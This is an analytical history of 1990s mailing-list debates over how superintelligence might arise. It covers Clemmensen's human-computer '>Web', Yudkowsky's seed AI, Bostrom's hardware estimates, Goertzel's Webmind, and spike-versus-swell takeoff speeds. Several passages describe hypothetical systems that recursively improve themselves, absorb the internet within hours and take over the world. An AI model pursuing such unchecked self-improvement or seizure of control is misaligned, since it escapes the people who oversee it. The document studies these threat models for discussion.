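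### Why he preferred this route

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen considered several other ways to start the singularity and thought any of them could work. An assembler would probably do it by making enormous numbers of computers. Genetic engineering might produce people with much greater mental capacities, but he couldn't see how anyone would do it quickly. Neural implants relied on the assumption, which he regarded as unproven, that the brain had untapped potential and only needed a better connection. He thought AI research still had major gaps.

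Clemmensen's route had two advantages over the alternatives. It needed no conceptual breakthrough in the study of cognition or the brain, and each part had an immediate practical use, so people could develop the route gradually. Companies would pay for a better debugger or a clearer display without believing in the singularity, or having heard of it, whereas a partial theory of the mind may be worth nothing to a customer.

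Clemmensen claimed that nobody needs to understand the mind before the process starts. In September 1996 he argued that when engineers replace a complex evolved system, they can use its behaviour as the specification for a new design, which usually performs better. By analogy, they could design an improved brain if they completely understood the existing one. Because they didn't, he proposed leaving the brain alone and improving the computers attached to it.

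In the same post, Clemmensen replied to the problem of the chip manufacturer, whose staff use its present computers to design the next ones. He counted such a firm as a "primitive" precursor of his superintelligence, along with any software company that builds its new tools with its old ones. He thought these organisations had not set off a runaway process because they were not yet focused on improving themselves and their parts were not integrated tightly enough. One programmer improving his own tools avoids both problems, whereas the manufacturer's main business is selling chips and its engineers communicate through meetings and memos.

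Clemmensen chose one person for the human part partly because he thought a large group was not much more intelligent than its most intelligent member, as he had told Hanson just before describing the student. The best member could hand over some of the duller work, but in many groups the effort of communicating cancelled the gain. Sandberg answered that this depended on the task, since a group can do very well when its members can divide the work. Software development can partly be divided in this way, as the volunteers who wrote Linux showed.

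By 6 May 1998 Clemmensen was less sure that a single person would start the process. He listed three separate choices he had made in his paper: one person to start it, an instant transition, and one superintelligent being afterwards. He admitted that he had not explained the alternatives properly. He called the argument against larger groups "weaker", and thought that a small team in a laboratory might start the process, or even (with a smiley) an internet mailing list.

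Clemmensen still gave pure AI "a near-zero probability". He thought it was harder to achieve than a collaboration between a human and a computer, so he expected the collaboration to come first. The collaboration would then improve its computer part so rapidly that it would take over the world before a second superintelligence could appear, and nobody would ever build an AI from scratch. The superintelligence might later discard the human component it began with.

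The step from "harder" to "near-zero" holds only if the gap in difficulty is large and the first superintelligence to arrive wins everything. If the takeover took ten years instead of a day, an AI project that was a few years behind could still finish. Clemmensen had called for estimates of the gap in 1996 but had not measured it, and in 1998 his case against AI was still only his judgement that it was harder.

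### The supercooled liquid

Clemmensen used the word "singularity" out of respect for Vinge, but he didn't think it was accurate. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. *Paths to the Singularity* describes technical progress as growing exponentially, with the rate jumping at inventions such as the printing press and the computer. After >Web, such jumps would follow one another very rapidly. Progress would then grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

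He preferred a comparison from physics. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point because ice needs something to start forming on. A slight disturbance or a small ice crystal makes this supercooled water freeze suddenly. Clemmensen was already writing of a seed and a phase change in October 1996, and a year later he described a container of cold water. In his fullest version, Clemmensen (May 1998) compared the raw computing power available on the internet to the liquid and "some as-yet-undeveloped software" to the seed crystal.

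The comparison explains how a very small cause could have a very large effect. One programmer doesn't have to supply the energy for the change, just as a crystal doesn't have to cool the water. The comparison also gives the programmer a part in starting the change. When another subscriber described a superintelligence that emerges from a network, Clemmensen replied in July 1998 that his was "not purely an emergent phenomenon", since it began with a programmer joined to a set of development tools.

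Supercooled water does not freeze all at once, because freezing releases heat. At minus ten degrees Celsius, only about an eighth of it turns to ice immediately, and the rest freezes as the heat escapes. Similarly, >Web's first phase stops when it has used up the spare capacity of existing computers.

Supercooled water looks exactly like ordinary cold water until it freezes, so Clemmensen could use the comparison to explain why nothing had happened yet. He told Hanson in October 1996 that the internet had not reached critical mass, and that the last missing piece might be a particular program. Hanson replied that software for visualisation, decision support and storing knowledge had been around for a while, so Clemmensen must be counting on some special effect of a feature that no such program had yet shown. The complaint is fair, because an unspecified missing program could explain a delay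 of any length. But just as a thermometer can show whether water is below its freezing point, it is possible to check roughly whether the internet had the computing power that Clemmensen's scenario required.

### How much computing power the internet had

In October 1997, Clemmensen wrote that the web "now has or will shortly have" the hardware a superhuman intelligence would need, but he gave no figures. The following estimate is this report's own calculation and uses published figures for each input.

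The first input is the number of machines. Network Wizards, a company that surveyed the internet twice a year, counted 9.5 million hosts in January 1996, according to MIT's *Internet Growth*. A host here is a machine address listed in the internet's directories, and many of these addresses had no working machine behind them. The company therefore sent a test signal, or "ping", to one per cent of the addresses and estimated from the replies that 1.7 million machines were connected and responding. By January 1998 it counted 29.7 million hosts, of which 5.3 million replied, according to UC Irvine's *Some Statistics from Network Wizards*.

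The second input is speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Bostrom quotes Moravec's figures for personal computers, which are 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 MIPS in 1995 and over 100 MIPS in 1997. For a sense of scale, Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* gives 1,000 MIPS as just enough for a moving robot to build a coarse map, so the robot would need more than thirty of the 1995 machines. Multiplying hosts by speed, and treating one instruction as one operation, gives these totals:

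| | January 1996 | January 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one machine | 30 MIPS | 100 MIPS |
| All listed hosts, operations per second | 285 trillion | 2,970 trillion |
| Hosts that answered, operations per second | 51 trillion | 530 trillion |

Bostrom's estimates for the human brain run from 100 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations per second. He got the higher figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second along each connection and 5 bits per signal. The product is 250,000 trillion, but Bostrom gave only its order of magnitude. The lower figure comes from Moravec, who compared nerve cells in the retina with the computing that a robot needs to do the same job of finding edges in an image, then scaled the result up to the whole brain.

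By the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the internet of January 1996 had the power of between half a brain and three brains. By the higher estimate, it was too small by a factor of 350 if every listed host was real, and by nearly 2,000 if only the responding machines count. Two years later the totals were about ten times as large, comfortably above the lower estimate but still 34 to 190 times too small for the higher one. At the same rate of growth, they would have passed the higher estimate in 2001 or 2002, so "will shortly have" was a reasonable guess about the total.

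The inputs err in both directions. Many machines on the internet in January 1996 were older and slower than a new PC of 1995, and at an average of 10 MIPS the totals would be a third as large. Servers and workstations could be faster. A single computer can count as several hosts, as Tech Monitor noted of a later survey, but machines that are switched off or behind a strict firewall don't answer a ping. Some sites also refused to hand over their lists of machines, about 800 of 17,000 domains in January 1992, according to IETF documentation of the method. The time of day matters too. About 60 per cent of the 9.5 million hosts were American, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported, so at four in the morning in Massachusetts many of them would have been idle and free for other work, and others would have been off.

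The choice between Bostrom's two estimates matters more than any of these errors, and it depends on software. The lower estimate applies only if programmers can replace each group of about a thousand neurons with a short program that does the same job. In 1997 nobody knew enough about the cortex to do this, though Bostrom thought the knowledge might be available between 2004 and 2008. Without it, programmers would have to simulate neurons one by one, which takes more computing power. So the internet had enough hardware for a mind only if somebody also had this kind of theory, which Clemmensen hoped would not be needed.

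Clemmensen could fairly object that >Web didn't have to imitate a brain, since it already included a human one. The human would recognise patterns and make decisions, so the computers needed only enough power to search, calculate and draw pictures. This makes his premise easier to satisfy, but it removes the only available standard for "enough", which was the power needed to imitate a brain. In 1996 a single workstation could already do all three jobs to some extent, and Clemmensen never said how much more power would turn the student and his tools into a superintelligence.

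Adding up the speeds of separate machines also leaves out the connections between them. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, so the 1996 internet was nominally between 34 and 190 times as powerful. Bostrom nevertheless treated the supercomputer as the best machine available. He knew of a project to obtain 10 trillion operations per second from 100,000 volunteers' computers, or 100 MIPS each, which agrees with Moravec's figure for 1997. The volunteers would install a screen saver that accepted work from a central machine. Bostrom wrote that this approach worked best for tasks that were very easy to divide, such as trying every possible key to a code, and that faster connections would improve it.

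Breaking a code works over slow connections because each computer can work alone for hours and send back a short answer. A brain simulation is harder to distribute. If neurons signal 100 times a second, a simulation running at the speed of a real brain has to exchange results every ten milliseconds, and light in an optical fibre takes about twice that long to cross North America. Bostrom thought brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide and might one day run over the internet, but with such delays they would have to run slower than a brain or keep most of the traffic between neurons inside each machine.

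Some of the student's work is easy to divide among computers. His program could send a thousand altered versions of itself to a thousand computers, test them all at once and collect the scores. Deciding which alterations are worth testing is harder to divide, because each idea depends on the results of the previous one. The student also needs a picture that responds to his joystick as quickly as Doom does, which would require him to rely mainly on the machines in his own building.

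## The case for a deliberately designed system

Clemmensen's student supplied the judgement that his tools lacked. People who preferred the engineered scenario wanted to build that judgement into the machine, but they disagreed about how much of a mind they would have to design. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design the mind itself, or at least its first version. Bostrom thought they could design something simpler that learned, and later considered copying a human brain, which would take hardly any design. Ben Goertzel, who helped found a company to build a mind for the internet, combined a detailed design with extensive learning. Sandberg's gradual succession of minds was compatible with any of these approaches.

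### Seed AI

Yudkowsky told the list in November 1999 that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture, the overall plan of its parts and how they work together. Without human involvement, it redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can develop nanotechnology. Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists had dreamed of software that improves itself since their field began.

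The design came out of Yudkowsky's argument with Max More, who was sure that someone would build a human-level AI but doubted that a vastly superhuman one would follow immediately. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of an AI that would settle the matter, and realised that he was writing a separate document. He announced it in September 1998, in a post titled *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, as "a fairly massive tome, about halfway complete at 210K".

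A subscriber named Matt Gingell objected that anyone who had written a program that could understand and improve itself in an open-ended way had already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that this was the entire problem of seed AI. Clemmensen's student needed only a night's work, but Yudkowsky had "absolutely no delusion" that a transhuman AI would be small. He complained that AI researchers built only what a small team could finish in a year, one piece of one problem at a time.

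### The parts of the design

Yudkowsky divided the AI into domain modules, which he called "domdules". Gingell thought these were stores of knowledge arranged around a central model of the world, as in older AI programs. Yudkowsky replied that they contained small pieces of code for handling basic matters such as causality and similarity, and that none of them would be about cars or the French Revolution. He used "world-model" to mean the combined contents of all the modules, not a separate component.

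Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive code directly. People see a cube without calculating its edges because the visual cortex does that for them, but they have no equivalent for programs. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) compares a person writing code to someone trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex. Yudkowsky based the module on the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who had described an intermediate stage between a flat image and solid objects. Marr called this stage "2½-D", and Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI needed "2.5D code".

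Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, explained that a codic cortex notices simple features of code first, then more complex ones. For example, it might notice a loop, and then notice that the loop calculates the same number every time. It would not write programs by itself, and other modules would decide what to do about the loop. *Re: Seed AI*, a list post that is almost certainly also his, names modules for analysing causes and for trying out combinations of parts, and attributes the ability to improve code to all the modules together.

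### Why it had to understand its own code

Yudkowsky argued that an AI with no understanding of its architecture "can only optimize optimizers". It could speed up its own routines, including the ones that search for improvements, but it couldn't give itself a new kind of ability, so it would eventually run out of routines to speed up. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program that Lenat wrote before he began Cyc. EURISKO made discoveries with rules of thumb, some of which worked on other rules, but its acknowledged weakness was that it couldn't program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck at a similar point until it understood program architecture, after which it could write new abilities and better versions of itself. He attached "no great force" to the idea that this was the last obstacle.

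If he was right, the optimising that fills most of the night in Clemmensen's story would level off instead of running away.

Hal Finney, another subscriber, asked how each version of a seed AI would know that the next one was better. Designing a better designer can't be the only test, since that designer would face the same question. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not design a successor from scratch, which would take at least as much intelligence as its human designers had. It would replace one module at a time, and a module can have a simple test. Examples are speed, depth of search, or whether a new chess module beats Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He was less comfortable with "pattern-catchers", components that programmers train rather than design. They don't divide easily into modules, and he had written that measuring their skill at improving themselves led to circular logic.

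The people who wrote a seed AI would understand most of it at first, but Yudkowsky's own argument implies that they would understand less and less over time. Efficient code has no repetition, so code becomes harder to follow as it improves. Damien Sullivan had objected that a person with enough paper and time could work through any computation by hand. Yudkowsky answered that someone might train a dog to push the symbols around, so working through the steps is different from understanding them.

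Nobody could check these claims against a working program. When a subscriber asked Yudkowsky in June 1999 whether he had started building one, he replied, "Not yet." In May 2000 he announced a second version of the document, a 180-kilobyte text, and wrote in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000).

### Designing a learner

Bostrom expected programmers to design much less. He thought a brain-like machine would need fast hardware, good learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already provide the input, and the machine could act through robot limbs and a speaker. It would learn as a child does, from adults and the objects around it.

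In 1997 most programmers trained neural networks by backpropagation, which traces errors in the output back through the network and adjusts the connections that caused them. Bostrom thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Later AI systems showed he was wrong about the scaling. Backpropagation also needed more detailed feedback than the real world usually provides. Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, needed no such feedback and was closer to biology, but nobody had explained how it could account for everything people learn. Bostrom guessed that the brain used only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that scientists were close to knowing them.

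He considered the initial architecture a more serious problem. If evolution had given the brain a separate and complicated mechanism for each ability, programmers would have to discover each one and code it by hand. Several experiments suggested that it had not. When researchers routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. Children often recover abilities after damage to the cortex because other areas take over.

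Some whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no human-level language, which made them a possible counterexample. Bostrom replied that a few simple differences could explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. The ferret experiments show that one area of cortex can do another's job, but not how much structure all areas share at birth, and a programmer would have to reproduce that structure. Bostrom allowed fifteen years for neuroscientists to learn enough, which he called "a wild guess".

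The builders of such a machine would know its learning rules, its initial network and the data they had given it, but not what it had learned. Bostrom believed that most of the organisation of an adult brain comes from experience, and the same would be true of the machine. Its builders could print out the strength of every connection and still be unable to explain one of its decisions.

### When the hardware would arrive

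Bostrom's dates for hardware as fast as the brain depend on how often computers double in speed. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 was about six doublings short of his lower estimate for the brain, 100 trillion operations per second, and about sixteen short of the upper one, 100,000 trillion. If each doubling took 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines. Bostrom trusted the trend for only about fifteen years, and his dates for the upper estimate fall beyond that period.

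The lower estimate held up well. In October 2005 he added a postscript reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second.

Bostrom also responded to Clemmensen's low opinion of AI research, arguing that AI had failed in the 1970s and 1980s because the computers were too weak. He quoted Moravec, who had calculated that AI laboratories were stuck for decades at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Bostrom noted that the programs had been about as intelligent as insects. On this account, better computers would make it easier to fill the gaps that Clemmensen saw in the field.

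Weak computers probably explain part of the failure, but the field may also have lacked ideas. The 2005 postscript reports "no dramatic breakthrough" in general AI, even though the fastest computer had passed the lower estimate. This is only weak evidence of a lack of ideas, because most AI researchers couldn't use that computer. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had meant to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it a less than 50 per cent chance.

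### Copying a brain

The 2005 postscript also discusses uploading. Researchers would map one person's brain in three dimensions, perhaps with the help of nanotechnology, and run the result on a computer. At first the copy would work exactly like the original. On a faster computer it would think faster, which Bostrom called weak superintelligence. Someone might then improve its architecture to produce strong superintelligence, which would be better than a human mind as well as faster.

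Copying a brain requires less theory than designing a learner but probably much more computing power. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute started in 2005, planned to simulate a piece of cortex with 10,000 neurons on a machine that performed 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 20 million trillion operations per second, or 200 times his upper estimate from 1997. Even that may be too low, because scaling the project's figures to the 100 billion neurons in his original paper gives ten times as much.

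To copy a brain, people would need to know how neurons and their connections behave, but not what any group of neurons does. They might still predict the copy's behaviour better than that of a machine that had learned from data, because they could ask people who had known the original. This advantage would shrink once someone started improving the copy. To improve it deliberately, they would also need to know what its groups of neurons do.

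### Webmind

Goertzel's project was partly a designed mind and partly a designed learner. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalled that in early 1998 his company, Intelligenesis (later Webmind Inc.), had six founders and enough money for a few months. He wanted to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The company grew until 50 scientists and engineers on four continents were working on the project. The program was meant to run on the internet. The first chapter of *Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999), a book he wrote during those years, is titled "The Network is the Computer is the Mind".

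In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He believed that "mind engineers" had to do much of the work that evolution had done for the human brain. His team's design stored everything as nodes and links. A node could be a text, a series of numbers or a concept, and a link recorded a relationship such as similarity or implication. The design had about a hundred kinds of node and a dozen kinds of link. Other parts of the program passed attention along the links, looked for new relationships, merged or split nodes and deleted those that proved useless.

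The program had to delete information because no computer could store everything. It might learn from many observations that birds fly, keep that generalisation and delete its records of individual birds. If it had also learned that flying objects can fall, it could infer that birds can fall without a stored example. Goertzel's engineers designed these processes, but the program would form most of its own concepts, so the engineers would understand each process better than they understood the mind that the processes produced together.

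Goertzel planned for clusters of AI servers across the internet, each cluster a separate mind. The clusters would assign tasks to people's home computers and provide intelligence to commercial websites. He expected the internet as a whole to become a coherent intelligence within ten years as these minds interacted. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he compared this event to a birth. His scenario resembles the idea of the internet waking up, except that engineers would first have to build the minds that brought this about.

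Goertzel thought that a few dozen powerful PCs could run most of the system. Real-time conversation might take a supercomputer, and learning new procedures could run in the background on millions of PCs. At the rate of growth that Bostrom assumed, a PC in 2001 would have run at roughly 600 to 1,600 MIPS. A few dozen of them would have had less than a thousandth of even the lower estimate of the brain's computing power. Goertzel expected the first version to be much stupider than people overall, but he thought a later version would compete with them within a couple of years.

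Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about when the AI should start to rewrite itself. He wanted to build a fairly intelligent program first, teach it about programming, let it practise on simple programs, and only then allow it to improve its own code. He argued that any intelligent program able to run on real computers would be large and intricate, and so very hard to improve. A small self-modifying program would be easy to write, but waiting for it to become intelligent would be like repeating the evolution of life. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to begin earlier and help produce the first intelligent version, but he wasn't certain he had read Yudkowsky correctly.

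Yudkowsky planned to test one module at a time, but Goertzel reported from the Webmind team's experience that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation was often very different from the best way to build it into a whole. A new module could therefore pass its own test and still make the AI worse. However, the settings that worked best for a module alone were usually at least acceptable in the combined system, so such tests were a reasonable place to start.

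Webmind Inc. never finished the program. Goertzel's *WebMind* describes it as business software that answered questions about texts and figures, so the team was also trying to earn money from the program while still building it. Clemmensen had argued that his own route would attract investment because each part was useful by itself. Webmind Inc. closed around the start of April 2001, during the collapse of technology shares, which ruined many companies with more modest plans. Goertzel hoped that new funding would let the program hold its first "moderately intelligent conversations" in 2002.

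### Whether a person could supply the general ability

Goertzel's experience with modules led him to the main argument against joining existing tools. A module does one kind of job, needs one kind of input and can't adapt when circumstances change. Clemmensen's knowledge base and decision-support system were modules in this sense. Even when they are connected, each still does its own job, so something else has to recognize that a problem is new, decide which tool could help and translate between the tools. Goertzel thought this general ability would appear only if engineers designed the modules to share one representation of the world and work as a whole.

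Yudkowsky also thought that a useful intelligence had to be complete. When a subscriber, Billy Brown, suggested building a powerful tool without some of a seed AI's features, such as sentience, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that these were "too central to useful intelligence" to remove.

Clemmensen could accept nearly all of this, because he relied on a human to fill the gaps in AI research. A person already has general intelligence, so Clemmensen didn't have to wait for researchers to create it. Goertzel's account of the field even supports him, because Goertzel quoted the AI theorist Peter Voss, who said that 80 per cent of AI researchers didn't want to work on general intelligence. Of those who did, 80 per cent worked on something else because of journals and funding bodies, and 80 per cent of the remainder had the wrong ideas. Taken literally, this leaves fewer than one researcher in a hundred,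 and Voss added that nearly all of those lacked resources.

But the person also has to work closely with the tools. Yudkowsky imagined combining Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it had beaten in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, as part of the same thought, search a million positions for the answer in a fraction of a second. At a chess computer, Kasparov would have to type in the question, read the answer and work out what it means. Clemmensen's display software was meant to narrow this gap between person and computer by using the visual cortex that people already have, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to give the machine a new cortex for code. Clemmensen's solution was far cheaper to build, but it depended on finding a good way to show a program visually.

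Yudkowsky also preferred AI because improving human intelligence takes two steps. Technology has to improve the person, who then has to improve the technology. He was thinking mainly of brain surgery, which would need years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be fully effective. Those delays hardly apply to Clemmensen's proposal, in which a programmer could install a better tool and use it the same afternoon. Yudkowsky's more general point does apply. A seed AI improves itself, or as Yudkowsky put it, "C" optimizes "C". In >Web, only the computer half of the system improves, at least until it can do without the human.

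Hanson doubted that there was a general ability that someone could design. He reminded Yudkowsky that Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big improvements, and that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat began Cyc for that reason. If he was right, people could make existing tools more intelligent by adding knowledge to them, though this would take years. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky replied, arguing that Cyc had failed in all its major goals. Goertzel thought that Cyc had produced a "somewhat useful" database and an ordinary program for reasoning with it. Yudkowsky and Goertzel had rival designs to promote, but Cyc had been running for more than a decade, and neither Hanson nor Clemmensen could point to general intelligence in it.

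### Whether design outperforms evolution

On 23 September 1996, Clemmensen claimed that a designed system generally performs better than the evolved one it replaces. His opponents could have used this claim against him. Human brains evolved, so by that reasoning a designed mind should perform better than a brain. It should also perform better than >Web, which would combine a brain with programs written for other purposes.

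His evidence came mostly from software. When programmers replace an "evolved" program, one that has been patched for years, they know what the new program has to do because they can run the old one and see what it does. Moravec's retina calculation used much the same method, since researchers already knew that the cells he considered detect edges. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was a thousand times smaller than the estimate for simulating every neuron. This suggests that design can outperform evolution by a wide margin, provided that the designers know what the evolved part is for.

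Nobody knew how most of the cortex worked, which was Clemmensen's reason for leaving the brain alone. His claim therefore supports his opponents on which kind of mind would eventually be better, but not on which would come first. He expected >Web to come first and do the redesigning. Bostrom's proposal weakens this defence, because building a learner requires understanding how brains learn, which is much less than understanding completely how they work.

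Yudkowsky, who had the most ambitious design, considered both that programmers might do worse than evolution and that they might do better. If they did worse, he wrote in 1998, even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. It could take up a tenth of the internet of 2018 and still run extremely slowly. If they did better, a human-equivalent AI might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, and could perhaps have run on the internet of the time.

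## Whether a small start could run away in days

Clemmensen allowed >Web a few hours to absorb the internet and three weeks at most to direct its first factories. Better tools had been helping people build better tools for decades without anything of the kind happening, so the existence of a loop doesn't explain these times. For one programmer's work to run away within days, four things have to be true:

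- The system understands itself well enough to know what to change.
- Large improvements are easy to find, and plenty of them exist.
- Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
- The system needs no outside specialists along the way.

### Self-understanding and easy improvements

In September 1996 Hanson and Clemmensen were arguing about whether a superintelligence would bother to send probes to other stars. Clemmensen said that people and corporations can do little to improve themselves, but a superintelligence with a large computer component could understand and reprogram itself. Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than people do. Even if it did, he added, "that doesn't mean such understanding will lead to much improvement".

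Clemmensen replied that people already understand computation, so an SI could too. This applies only to the computer half of >Web. The human half, which made the decisions in Clemmensen's design, would understand itself no better than before. A programmer also can't work out which new decision-support system would reach better conclusions just from knowing how a processor carries out each instruction.

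Hanson then compared self-improvement with economic policy. People understand the basics of the world economy and can change it for the better, but it doesn't grow explosively, because good changes are hard to find and most bring only a small gain. To Hanson, Clemmensen seemed to be imagining a long series of "big wins" that were fairly easy to find. Hanson accepted that this might be right if human minds turned out to be badly designed.

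Clemmensen accepted the description and defended it. He thought the economy was a poor comparison, since engineers understand computers much better than anyone understands economies. He also pointed out that for thirty years, every eighteen months of work had doubled what computers could do. He knew that this trend, Moore's law, was purely empirical, but it hadn't slowed despite predictions every year that physics would soon slow it down.

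He could have added that a government needs the cooperation of millions of people to reform an economy, while a programmer can install a change in a minute.

Thirty years of such doublings multiply computing power by about a million, so Clemmensen had good evidence that large improvements can continue for a long time. But the same record is evidence against his claim about speed, because chip designers in 1996 had vastly better computers than those in 1966 and still needed eighteen months for the next doubling. The work had become harder, which offset any help from the better computers. Clemmensen replied that all of this had happened before any intelligence had a computer as one of its parts.

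### An example with invented numbers

A simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows what the two men disagreed about. Suppose that each improvement makes research g times faster, and that each requires d times as much work as the one before. If the first step takes time T, the second takes T × d/g, and step n takes T(d/g)^n, counting from n = 0. Let T be 2 hours and g be 2.

| | Tenth step | First ten steps together | What happens |
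|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 14 seconds | just under 4 hours | All later steps fit into the time left before the 4 hours are up |
| d = 2 | 2 hours | 20 hours | Every step takes 2 hours |
| d = 3 | about 77 hours | about 9 days | Each step takes longer than the one before |

In all three cases, ten steps make research 1,024 times faster. Only d = 1 gives a runaway in the strict sense, but d = 2 completes the ten steps in less than a day. Even d = 3 completes them in under ten days, although the next ten would take about a year and a half. So research in Clemmensen's scenario could have sped up dramatically within a week without a true runaway, provided that the first step took hours and doubled the speed of research. If each step took eighteen months, as in Moore's law, the d = 2 case would need fifteen years.

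Hanson's point that most improvements are minor matters less than his point that they are hard to find. If each improvement sped up research by only 1 per cent and the work never got harder, a process whose first step took two hours would still run away in a little over eight days. If the work became 2 per cent harder each time, each step would take longer than the one before.

Yudkowsky had published the d = 1 case with years instead of hours. In his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, computers as intelligent as people take two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing power becomes infinite four years after the start.

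Hanson disputed this argument in September 1998, in an exchange of posts about Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He believed that the number of people developing hardware had grown over the previous half-century without a proportional drop in the doubling time, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also did not think that doubling the number of developers next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan noted that engineers already used each chip to design a faster one. He agreed that computers would take over more of the work, but he did not see why the result would be explosive rather than exponential.

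Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback. He said it wasn't plausible as an actual scenario, partly because nobody could justify assuming that the eighteen-month doublings would continue forever. He still thought that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce a transhuman AI within five years, given as much computing power as a brain, and that the singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". A year is almost nine thousand times as long as an hour, so he was confident that there would be a runaway but knew very little about how fast it would be.

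Hal Finney defended a version of the argument that doesn't depend on how chips are made. He suggested that computers might so far have been too weak to affect the rate of progress, and would start to matter once their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even if total computing power determined the pace of progress and kept growing at the same rate, progress would double only about every two years.

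### Sandberg's succession of minds

Sandberg had objected earlier in September 1996 that everyone in the discussion seemed to assume superintelligence would appear out of nowhere. Sandberg described the typical story as a "nanoworkstation at MIT" that transcends during the night and takes over the world. A month later Clemmensen posted a very similar story, his tale of the MIT student.

Sandberg expected subhuman and human-level minds to come first, so he thought people would learn about the dangers as they went along. By the time a superintelligence existed, there would already be many other minds, including many human-level ones and "armies of dog-sized beings", which might limit what it could do.

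Clemmensen replied that Sandberg must be thinking of machines alone. The first superintelligence Clemmensen had in mind included the experimenter, so it would be above human level from the first night, and nobody would see a subhuman version.

The order in which minds arrive doesn't determine how long people have to prepare. In the d = 1 case, a system could pass through every level of intelligence between a dog and a superintelligence in about an hour. Sandberg recognized this, saying people would learn the dangers "unless the growth is very fast and uncontrolled". But Clemmensen and Hanson were disputing whether growth would be that fast, so Sandberg needed a separate argument that it would be slow, which he gave in May 1998.

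### Spike and swell

By then Sandberg agreed with Clemmensen that collaborations between humans and computers were the most likely route to superintelligence, but he was less sure about the comparison with supercooled liquid. He was "very sceptical" that a single breakthrough could set off a process that left everyone but its inventor behind, because nothing like it had ever happened.

Clemmensen answered by setting out the two positions along three axes, and called them the spike and the swell:

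| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the team that starts it | One person, or a few at most | Much of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| Time the transition takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Number of superintelligences afterwards | One, possibly with people inside it who seem to be independent | Probably many |

Sandberg called this "a good summary", though he had estimated a shorter time, "a few years". The axes can also vary independently. For example, a government laboratory with thousands of staff might produce a single mind in a week.

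Damien Broderick, from whose book Clemmensen had borrowed the word "spike", was less pleased. In *Spike or Swell* (Broderick, 1998), he said he had meant it only as a memorable synonym for the singularity. He didn't expect the change to happen overnight or even within a year. He thought it looked like a wall from a distance, and nobody could yet see whether it was swelling or shooting straight up.

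Clemmensen said the disagreement was about what happens after somebody finds a way to amplify intelligence. On the spike view, the amplified person is clever enough to find the next technique quickly, perhaps in another field. On the swell view, a better interface helps its inventors design interfaces, but to improve networks they have to pass it on to networking specialists. Sandberg described this as the difference between amplifying general intelligence and amplifying particular skills.

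Sandberg suggested that a system that helps people design software might improve itself rapidly, then stall when the user interface became the bottleneck. Further progress would then need research in a different subject, how people and computers interact. The same thing could happen again with chips or nanotechnology. An amplified programmer could try to learn nanotechnology from the beginning, but Sandberg thought it might be quicker to amplify people who already knew the subject. Even that could be awkward if each user's interface had become too personal for anyone else to use.

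He also pointed out that no one person can build a car from scratch, because the necessary knowledge, from mining and metalworking to electronics and chemistry, is spread among thousands of people. A superintelligence might likewise need software engineering, economics, neuroscience and much else, with a whole community trying different solutions in parallel. There were also ordinary delays, such as building hardware, recovering from expensive mistakes and sleeping for a third of the time.

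Sleep can't matter much, since a programmer who never slept would gain at most 50% more hours. The car comparison only partly counts against Clemmensen, because nobody has to build a car from scratch to drive one. His student started with Linux, which already contained the work of hundreds of specialists, and >Web planned to buy companies along with the people in them. But buying gets a person what others have already worked out. When the next step needs new knowledge, somebody has to do the research, and Clemmensen gave no reason to think that one amplified programmer could do it in every field at once.

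Copying gives an AI a way around the shortage that the student didn't have. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems as adding more to the research workforce as they become better and faster. Once one program has learned nanotechnology, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow, whereas >Web had only one human part and no way to copy it.

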